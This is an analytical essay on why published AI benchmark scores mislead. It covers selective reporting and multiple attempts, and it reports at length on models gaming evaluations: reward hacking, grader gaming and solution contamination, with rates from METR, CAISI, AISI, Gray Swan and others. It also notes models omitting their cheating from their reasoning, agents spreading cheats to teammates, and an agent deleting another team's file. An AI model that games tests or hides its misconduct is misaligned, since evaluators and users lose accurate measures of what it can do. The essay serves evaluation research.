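Extra attempts can also raise a score a lot. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Sol went from 55.9 to 68.7 per cent. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, four independent attempts would have taken it to 96 per cent, so it must fail many of the tasks almost every time. OpenAI published both the one-attempt and four-attempt scores. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5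 Flash defines a single attempt as one that uses neither parallel computing nor majority voting, in which a model answers several times and submits the most common answer.

Some settings are harder to judge. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, a programming test, with an added prompt that asked for "clean, mergeable code" and discouraged unnecessary test files. OpenAI said the prompt resembled one in its coding product and that nobody had optimised it for the test. Even with this prompt, Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5. On ExploitGym, a security test, OpenAI lifted the six-hour time limit for both of its own models, though it said this made little difference.

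OpenAI also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", which raises the best-of-several problem again. If six effort levels were equally good, the best of six scores would be about 1.27 standard deviations too high. Astra's top result with the Provider Adapter came at high effort, and the two levels above it scored slightly lower, which suggests that chance played some part. But more effort doesn't always help. On one Snorkel AI programming leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 14.3 per cent of tasks at medium effort and 12.8 per cent at extra-high effort.

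### The releases of September 2026

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within a few days of each other. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compares the scores they published for DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks. Anthropic reported 67.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, Google 73.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta 75.4 for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The developers ran their models under different conditions, which they only partly disclosed, so these scores do not reliably rank the models.

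DeepSWE has just 113 problems, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, so the top three scores are within about two problems of each other. Luck or small differences in settings could easily change their order.

Scores for the same model also differed between announcements.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
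| AutomationBench (office workflows), Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows), GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

OpenAI's OSWorld figure covers only the tasks that work without internet access. For AutomationBench, Marie suspects that the test version, harness, tools or scoring differed. Taking Opus 5's score from Meta's announcement and Sol's from Anthropic's gives a gap of about 31 points, compared with 4 to 9 points within any one announcement.

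Google also gave 75.4 per cent for Opus 5 on OSWorld, but it copied the figure from Anthropic, so the match doesn't confirm anything. Such copying is common. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* states that scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless otherwise noted, at the highest reasoning setting where available. Marie sees nothing improper in this if the test conditions match. But a developer may search for the best settings for its own new model and then compare it with rivals' older or less carefully tuned results.

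Outside tests ranked the models differently. For *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Analysis ran each model in a named harness, usually its developer's own. Fable 5.1, which had the lowest of the four DeepSWE scores, led the company's Coding Agent Index with 70. Astra scored 67, about the same as Muse Spark 1.3. That index combines several tests, so the different ranking doesn't show that any DeepSWE figure was wrong. On the company's broader Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. OpenAI included this unflattering result in its announcement, which is evidence against the idea that it published only favorable results.

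TNW reports that Fortune found, from archived copies of OpenAI's page, that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 to 2 per cent, then returned to 4.2. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, then settled at 83. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a milder explanation, that settings and grading are often still changing in the hours before a launch. Some of the edits also helped Anthropic's models. It is unclear from the available evidence which explanation is right, but a note of what had changed and why would have helped.

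### Results that never appear

A developer can also leave out whole benchmarks. Suppose it runs ten, and its model's scores vary around the level its general ability would predict, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the developer omits five results at random, the other five should still average close to that level, though readers have less evidence. If it publishes only the five most flattering results, they should average about 3.7 points above the predicted level, so together they overstate the model's ability even though each score is accurate.

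An index that depends on developers' own figures includes only the results they chose to report, and the fit cannot distinguish scores missing at random from scores left out because they were unflattering. The ECI limits this problem because Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other results from outside leaderboards. The index is most vulnerable to selective reporting when a model has few scores from sources other than its developer.

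Many scores are missing for innocent reasons. On Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* page, neither of the two OpenAI and Google models compared with it on secret game puzzles has a score. Epoch AI runs that test itself, so the models' developers didn't hide the scores. Gaps like these are close to random as long as the decision to run the test doesn't depend on how well the model is likely to do.

Refusals are harder to classify. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. Counting refusals as failures would understate what the models know, but leaving the models out of the tests hides that customers can't get answers to most of these questions. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used scores from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Those scores measure ability better, but most customers can't use Mythos.

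Leaderboards can also create gaps by collecting few new results for some models. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Those models kept their scores from old contests while visitors' prompts changed. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, when the tasks changed, altered the ranking of the others.

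The choice of benchmarks can decide which model comes first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 in September's ECI results, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering tests alone. Epoch AI published both comparisons, but a developer could have made either model look like the leader by reporting only one group of tests.

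## Models that get the score without doing the task

The model being tested can also raise its own score, often without anyone at the developer wanting it to. This happens partly because of how developers train models for work such as programming. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. The check is a proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose honest work on a hard task passes the check 30 per cent of the time, while a shortcut that leaves the problem unsolved passes 90 per cent. The shortcut earns three times as much reward on average, so a model that finds it will tend to keep using it, which researchers call reward hacking.

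Benchmarks for AI agents mostly use the same kind of automatic check, so a model that has learned to pass such checks without doing the task can do the same on a test it has never seen. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI which found that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader prefers, relative to what users or developers intend.

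When a model cheats on a benchmark, its score is too high even if the developer never targeted the benchmark and tried hard to prevent cheating. The developer's intentions matter for assigning blame, and a developer that knows its model cheated but publishes the raw score anyway is doing something close to selective reporting.

### What counts as cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published guidance on the problem in November 2025. In it, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation", in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets information during the test that gives away the answer. Unlike contamination of training data, this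 can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without fulfilling the task's purpose.

Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it has done anything wrong. NIST explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. Other teams use stricter definitions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) counts a confirmed violation only if the record shows a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself) and a connection to the grade. It calls a pass "unearned" if the model didn't really solve the task but the evidence doesn't meet those criteria. Cheating rates from different teams are therefore hard to compare.

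CAISI searched its old test records for successful cheating and found little. Cheating accounted for 0.3 per cent of the records on Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, and 4.8 per cent on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, two kinds of cheating accounted for 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed cases. CAISI found many more failed attempts. In one comparison, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, though guessing never worked.

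Cheating at those rates would hardly affect most scores. But the records came from models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some later models have cheated far more.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

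| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

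Dropping the doubtful runs removed all of METR's data on several long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

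Suppose a model passes nearly every task shorter than 8 hours and cheats on four of the five longest. If those four count as failures, the curve falls sharply through 50 per cent among the longest tasks. If they count as successes, the curve stays above 50 per cent for all the tasks, so the estimate has to be extrapolated far beyond the longest one. If they are left out, only one long task remains, and the estimate can change enormously depending on whether the model passed it.

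The choice also affected Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had estimated at least 16 hours. Either of the other two figures would put Sol well ahead of Opus 4.6 and probably ahead of Mythos Preview.

METR didn't choose between them, saying it did "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was probably the best evidence METR had, but it meant an independent evaluator was relying partly on the developer's own scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said the review was meant to check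 for confidential material and did not change its conclusions.

### What each way of counting assumes

An evaluator who wants to measure ability from a cheated run has to guess what the model would have done without cheating. Suppose a model could honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks, and it cheats successfully on 30 of the 100. The right score is 60 per cent, but whether a rule for scoring cheated runs gives that score depends on which tasks the model cheated on.

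| Where the model cheats | Cheating counts as failure | Cheated runs dropped | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on tasks it couldn't do | **60%** | 86% | 90% |
| Equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do | 42% | **60%** | 72% |
| Only on tasks it could do | 30% | 43% | **60%** |

Counting cheating as failure is right if the model cheats only when it can't do the task honestly. Dropping the cheating runs is right if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could do the task. That seems doubtful for Sol, since dropping its cheating runs left several long tasks with no data. Counting the runs as successes is right only if the model could have done all of those tasks honestly.

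There are other reasons to count cheating as failure. A customer may not want to pay for work that only looks finished, and NIST notes that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. But the same rule can mislead someone assessing risk, who needs to know what a model could do if it attempted the task properly. It would also benefit a developer that wanted to keep its model below a safety threshold.

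CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding cheated runs if they are rare and automatically counting them as failures if they are common. The choice makes little difference when only a few runs are affected, unless those runs are on the most informative tasks. When many are affected, no scoring rule can recover the missing information, so it's better to close the loophole or clarify the rules and run the test again.

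### The same models, told not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention cheating. The standard version told models to solve the puzzles legitimately, and the severe version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that it would mean automatic failure. A judge model and a pattern-matching program checked every run, and a person settled the cases still in doubt.

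At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and 78 of the 210 passes (37 per cent) involved cheating. CAISI's figure for the same benchmark was far lower, at 0.3 per cent, but CAISI counted only records in which cheating had produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and counted any pass in which the model had tried to cheat, so a pass could count even if the model searched for an answer, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself.

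The results for five of the models show how much the ranking could change. A clean solve is a pass with no sign of cheating.

| Model | Passes, baseline | Clean solves, baseline | Clean solves, standard instruction | Clean solves, severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
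| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Opus 4.8 had 19 passes to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 10, but 8 clean solves to Gemini's 9. GPT-5.4 tied with Gemini on passes but had far fewer clean solves. Each model attempted each puzzle only once under each instruction, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change a model's total by about four. Opus and Gemini are therefore effectively tied on clean solves, but chance probably doesn't explain why Opus's nine-puzzle lead disappeared.

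The original ranking was about right, though, and better than the ranking by clean solves at baseline. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles cleanly and Gemini solved 12. Opus 4.8 had cheated on many puzzles that it could solve without cheating. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean solves to 9, which suggests that it was much stronger than its baseline result implied.

The group as a whole showed a similar pattern. Leaving out Grok 4.20, whose run with the standard instruction failed, the models passed 42 per cent of the puzzles at baseline but solved only 27 per cent without cheating. With the standard instruction, they solved 36 per cent without cheating. If 36 per cent is close to their real ability, the baseline score was about 6 points too high when cheating counted as success and about 9 points too low when it counted as failure. These estimates are rough, because an instruction can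 change how a model works in other ways, and some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

### Cheating on SWE-Bench Pro

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, comparing tasks that several models from the same developer had passed. They found the largest changes on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that OpenAI recommended and later stopped recommending.

| Model | Tasks passed in the comparison | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
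|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

Cheating could also explain some of the passes on the benchmark's broken tasks.

A task counted as cheated if the model cheated in any of its passing attempts, even if it also passed honestly, so these percentages don't measure how much of each score was false. The comparison left out tasks that only some of the models had passed, and the test conditions varied. Luo and colleagues warn that the later models may have had less access to the solutions, so they don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

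Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, and at least 20 of those 24 passes involved no confirmed cheating. So a closely related model could do more than half of these tasks without cheating, much as in the Cybench experiment. This result is weaker evidence than that experiment because Fable 5.1 is a newer model and may also have remembered some of the solutions.

### Rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

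Some models cheat more often than others, which makes rankings less reliable. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of the company's own safety tests. For the reward-hacking test, it reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results.

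| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide, at 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so that model's exact rank among the low scorers means little. Still, no plausible error would put it near Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

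Subtracting these rates from a model's benchmark scores would be a mistake, because Gray Swan's definition includes harmful shortcuts that wouldn't raise a score on most tests, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. The effect on a benchmark also depends on how many of its tasks have a loophole and how many of those the model could have done anyway. For example, if 10 per cent of a benchmark's tasks had a loophole that always worked, and a model could do half of those tasks without cheating, it would gain about 3 points by cheating at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate and 0.04 at GPT-6.2 Astra's. Three points is a small part of a score of 70, but it's more than the gap between the top three DeepSWE scores that developers published in September.

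The same model can also cheat at very different rates in different settings. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 30.4 per cent on another. Luo and colleagues suggest that one reason might be that the model could see how the second set scored its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents built from six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did. A team of agents could therefore cheat on a benchmark at a very different rate from a single agent, even with the same underlying model.

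Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites a study that gave models impossible versions of programming tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in its security tests, although every model it checked had tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit that explanation better than they fit a steady rise with ability. METR raises the possibility that a fall in visible misbehaviour in future models could mean they have learned to avoid detection.

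### What developers and evaluators do about it

Some developers block loopholes before they run a test. Poolside, which makes programming models, found that all four agentic benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing leaked solutions from the test environments and offering the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. Poolside then had a judge model and human reviewers check the runs behind its published scores, and reported no significant cheating. DeepSeek restricts what its models can reach during training, and the developers of MiMo-V2.6 use a separate agent to search their training environments for leaks, according to Luo and colleagues. Fixing training could help more than fixing one benchmark, because a model that is never rewarded for cheating is less likely to learn to cheat.

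Others review the runs afterwards. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from the software engineering scores it published for Claude Opus 4.7, but Kouremetis and colleagues found no sign of similar audits in the security results of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. OpenAI did disclose Sol's behaviour. Transformer reports that the company said the model was too eager to finish tasks and interpreted instructions too permissively, and advised users to supervise its work on long programming tasks.

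Blocking internet access could also make a test understate what a model can do in practice, because it removes tools people normally use. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline, but it allows some internet access in security tests because models also use it for legitimate purposes, such as installing software or reading documentation.

A repair can also fail without anyone noticing. Luo and colleagues describe a fix that stopped the original cheat but left the answer available elsewhere, which was discovered only when models tried the task again. On another task, three models had passed by finding the answer instead of solving the task. After the repair, the same models passed only one of nine new attempts, and that pass was achieved without cheating.

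Reviewers can't rely on asking the model what it did. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt to cheat only when the model's actions show it, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. Otherwise, a model that revealed more could have a worse record than one that cheated just as often but revealed less.

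Checking actions also takes judgement. Two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34. Their automated system matched them on all 31 runs where they agreed on the exact label, but those were presumably the easier cases. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has got through. It also says that the extra checking slows its work when evaluators are under pressure to keep up with rapid model releases.

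## Whether private and little-known tests stay more accurate

One response to gaming is to rely on tests that developers haven't seen or don't care about. This advice conflates three properties: a test may be little known, so that few people follow its results; its questions and answers may be secret; or developers may have limited access to it. The last two differ because a developer can own a test that nobody else is allowed to read.

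| Test | Well known? | Questions and answers | What a developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | Public | Everything |
| A new test in an obscure paper | No | Often public | Everything, if it looks |
| FrontierMath | Yes | Secret, apart from 12 samples | OpenAI sees most of it, other developers far less |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Yes | Secret | Tasks reach its servers during testing |
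| ARC-AGI-2, private set | Yes | Secret | Nothing |
| A developer's internal test | Not outside the company | Secret | The owner sees everything, rivals see nothing |

Keeping questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers in training, but a developer that knows the format can still write thousands of similar practice tasks. Developers might be less likely to do this for a little-known test, but if its questions are online, they can still end up in training data by accident.

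### The argument from obscurity

A little-known test's score should stay closer to the ability it is meant to measure, because developers target it less. If customers don't read the score, a developer gains little by raising it. Engineers who have never looked at the test can't prepare a model for its format, and a developer that never runs it can't keep whichever version of a model happens to do best on it. Campbell trusted Chicago's census more than its voting statistics for the same reason.

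Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* gives a small demonstration that tests a program instead of an AI model. Luu had an AI agent spend a month building a regex engine, software that searches text for patterns. The agent used a public set of speed tests called rebar to improve the engine, and was told not to overfit but given little supervision. The engine became 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on rebar. On tests borrowed from another program, ripgrep, it was about 10 times slower, and some of those tests took too long to finish.

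The ripgrep tests weren't secret, but the agent hadn't been working towards them. This suggests that a test's accuracy depends on whether anyone has targeted it, and obscurity is only one way to prevent that. Luu then told the agent that it would be judged on a separate, held-out set of tests, and its improvements began to carry over moderately well. So a hidden test may improve behaviour even when everyone knows it exists.

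### Where the argument weakens

Obscurity is likely to protect the most useful tests from gaming for the shortest time. If a little-known test predicts which models people like, people will cite it and developers will start to care about it.

Obscure tests also give developers more scores to choose from. A developer that runs its model on 20 little-known tests and publishes only the most flattering score benefits from luck, much as it would by testing 20 versions of the model and picking the best, even if nobody has trained towards any of the tests. Readers will struggle to notice because they have few other results on the same test for comparison. An obscure test is more convincing when an outsider chose it and ran it on every model.

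Practice on known tests also raises scores on unknown ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models led on some tests mostly because they were better at multiple choice. Those models would presumably have much the same lead on a new multiple-choice test that no developer had heard of. Being little known doesn't protect a test from this unless it also uses an unfamiliar kind of task, such as Epoch AI's puzzles from a secret game.

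A low profile does even less to stop the models themselves from cheating, since a model can find a loophole in a test it has never seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and two of the models it tested still cheated in more than half of their runs. Little-known tests may be more vulnerable to this, because fewer people have looked for the loopholes.

Small tests also have more sampling error, so a small, obscure test is more accurate only if the error it avoids from gaming is larger than the sampling error it adds. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 7 points on a 50-question test and 1.6 points on a 1,000-question test. Suppose developers have inflated their scores on the larger test by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The larger test's combined error is then about 4.3 points, so it is still better for comparing two models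 than the ungamed small test, which would need about 135 questions to match it.

### What 60 benchmarks show

If secrecy or a low profile protected benchmarks from being worn out, private and less popular ones should take longer to saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text-based benchmarks. For each benchmark they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and calculated

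SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n),

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

S = exp(−R²).

Here n is the number of questions, and SE estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. R compares the actual gap with that estimate. The saturation index S is near 1 when the top five models score too similarly to tell apart and near 0 when their scores are far apart. An S of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation.

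On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth best 98.2. SE is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

The usual standard error divides by n. The researchers divided by the square root of n instead, so that the uncertainty would depend less on the size of the test, because a few of the benchmarks are very large. With the usual formula, SE for MATH-500 falls to 0.7 points and S to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Across the whole sample, switching to the usual formula left only 18.3 per cent of benchmarks in the same one of five saturation bands, though their order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The number of saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the formula, while comparisons between kinds of benchmark depend on it less.

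Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

| Feature | Link with saturation |
|---|---|
| Private test items | No detectable difference between 4 private and 56 public benchmarks |
| Citations, after controlling for age | Correlation 0.22, not significant (p = 0.12) |
| Use in developers' reports, after controlling for age | Correlation 0.05, not significant (p = 0.73) |
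| Age | 42.9% highly saturated among those up to two years old, 54.5% among those over five; not significant on its own |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks less saturated |
| Questions curated by experts | Less saturated than others of similar age |

In a statistical model that combined these features, age and size had the most consistent effects, and secrecy had no reliable effect. In slides for the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets under "Myth Busting" and say they have "no protective effect" once developers know what sort of questions to expect.

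That is too strong for a comparison with only four private benchmarks. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, and all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) would have given a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Comparing the index values themselves can detect more than comparing counts, but with four private benchmarks the study could still have missed a large benefit.

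The sample provides even less evidence about little-known tests, because it mostly compares popular benchmarks with very popular ones. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and the researchers added others that were heavily cited or filled gaps in the range of tests. Even within that range of popularity, a correlation of 0.22 from about 60 benchmarks is compatible with anything from no link to a correlation of about 0.45. Controlling for age may also remove part of the effect of fame, because older tests have had longer to become known.

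Akhtar and colleagues stress that a good benchmark can saturate because models have mastered the task, so saturation doesn't prove that scores are inflated. As a benchmark ages, developers have more time to tune their models to it, but models also improve, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't identify the cause.

Gaming can make a benchmark look less saturated than it is. Suppose the top five models score 80, 79, 78, 77 and 76 per cent on a 500-question test, which gives a saturation index of 0.90. If the leading model's developer then trains it on leaked answers and the model's score rises to 95 per cent, the index falls to 0.03. The benchmark then appears to separate the models well, but only because one score is false.

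### What OpenAI can see of FrontierMath

OpenAI has more access to FrontierMath, one of the best-known private tests, than any other developer, and it also competes on it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. It received the problems and solutions, except for a set of about 50 for which it was to get only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

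Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI has said that it should have been more open with them. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI's Besiroglu wrote that the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI could keep that promise and still use the scores to choose between versions of a model, though nobody has shown that it did.

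FrontierMath's held-out problems provide a check. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it had the solutions to 237 of the 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test. It also had 28 of the 48 research-level problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, but had not received the other 20. These figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

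| Model and part of the test | Problems with solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction overfitting would produce, but chance could easily explain it, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about −4 to 25 points. In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, and Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting".

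I̶t̶ would be a mistake to go further and treat Tier 4 as proof that nothing was wrong.

If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The held-out problems may be easier for models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them held out. These results aren't independent, because models tend to solve the same problems, but an easier held-out set could hide some overfitting.

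Testing other companies' models on the same two groups of problems would help separate the effect of OpenAI's access from differences in difficulty. If the held-out problems are easier, Claude and Gemini should also do better on them. If OpenAI's models have benefited from access, their lead over rivals should be larger on the problems OpenAI has seen. The comparison needs enough problems to detect a modest effect.

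Answers to secret test questions can also be available online. Epoch AI lets models search the web during this test, since the problems aren't online and mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but not quite the one the problem was meant to test.

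### ARC-AGI's two hidden sets

ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, one semi-private and one fully private, each with 120 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending the puzzles to the developers' servers. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that the puzzles could still leak. The project page, *ARC AGI 2*, describes the chance of a leak as low for the semi-private set and near zero for the fully private one.

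The private set is safer because programs tested on it can't use the internet. But as ARC Prize notes in its contest rules, this also excludes GPT, Claude and any other model that runs only on its developer's servers. These are the models that most readers of a capability index want to compare.

The private set works well for the contest itself. During the 2025 competition, the public standings used scores from the semi-private set, so entrants could adjust their programs in response. Scores on the private set then determined the winners, and entrants had to share their solutions before seeing those scores. An entrant who had got lucky on the semi-private set, or had tuned a program to it, would probably do worse on the private one.

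ARC Prize also calibrated the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets to within about 1 percentage point of one another, based on human and AI results, so that scores on them could be compared. A model that did far better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones would therefore look suspicious. Small gaps would mean little, because a score of 50 per cent on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

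Neither hidden set prevents practice on similar puzzles, because ARC Prize publishes training tasks that show the format. According to a description of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, private-only tests make contamination "impossible by design". That is close to true of the fully private set. It isn't true of practice on similar tasks, and for commercial models it depends on companies keeping their promises about data.

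### Tests that developers keep to themselves

A company's internal test is well protected from rivals, but the company itself can read every question, run the test as often as it likes and train towards it. The test is therefore a poor choice for comparing that company's models with a rival's. Even without deliberate tuning, a company will tend to write tests for the abilities it is working on.

Internal tests are more useful for following one company's progress. If the company tunes each new model to its tests about as much as it tuned the last one, the scores will be too high throughout, but the trend may still be roughly right. The company also has a good reason to keep the tests accurate, because it needs them to decide which training methods to pay for, and misleading scores would lead it to waste a lot of money.

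That reason gets weaker when the results serve another purpose. A score that once guided only engineers may now appear in a launch announcement or help determine whether the company has crossed a safety threshold, as the internal tests behind the AECI do. Outsiders can't check such a score unless the company gives them access. When OpenAI changed its published rate of false statements on an internal test and then changed it back, readers couldn't tell which figure was right.

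A company could recover some of the protection by having a separate team write a test, run it only a few times, and keep the questions from the people who train the models. An outside evaluator could then check the records. This would still require trust in the company, but less than an unexplained internal score does.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

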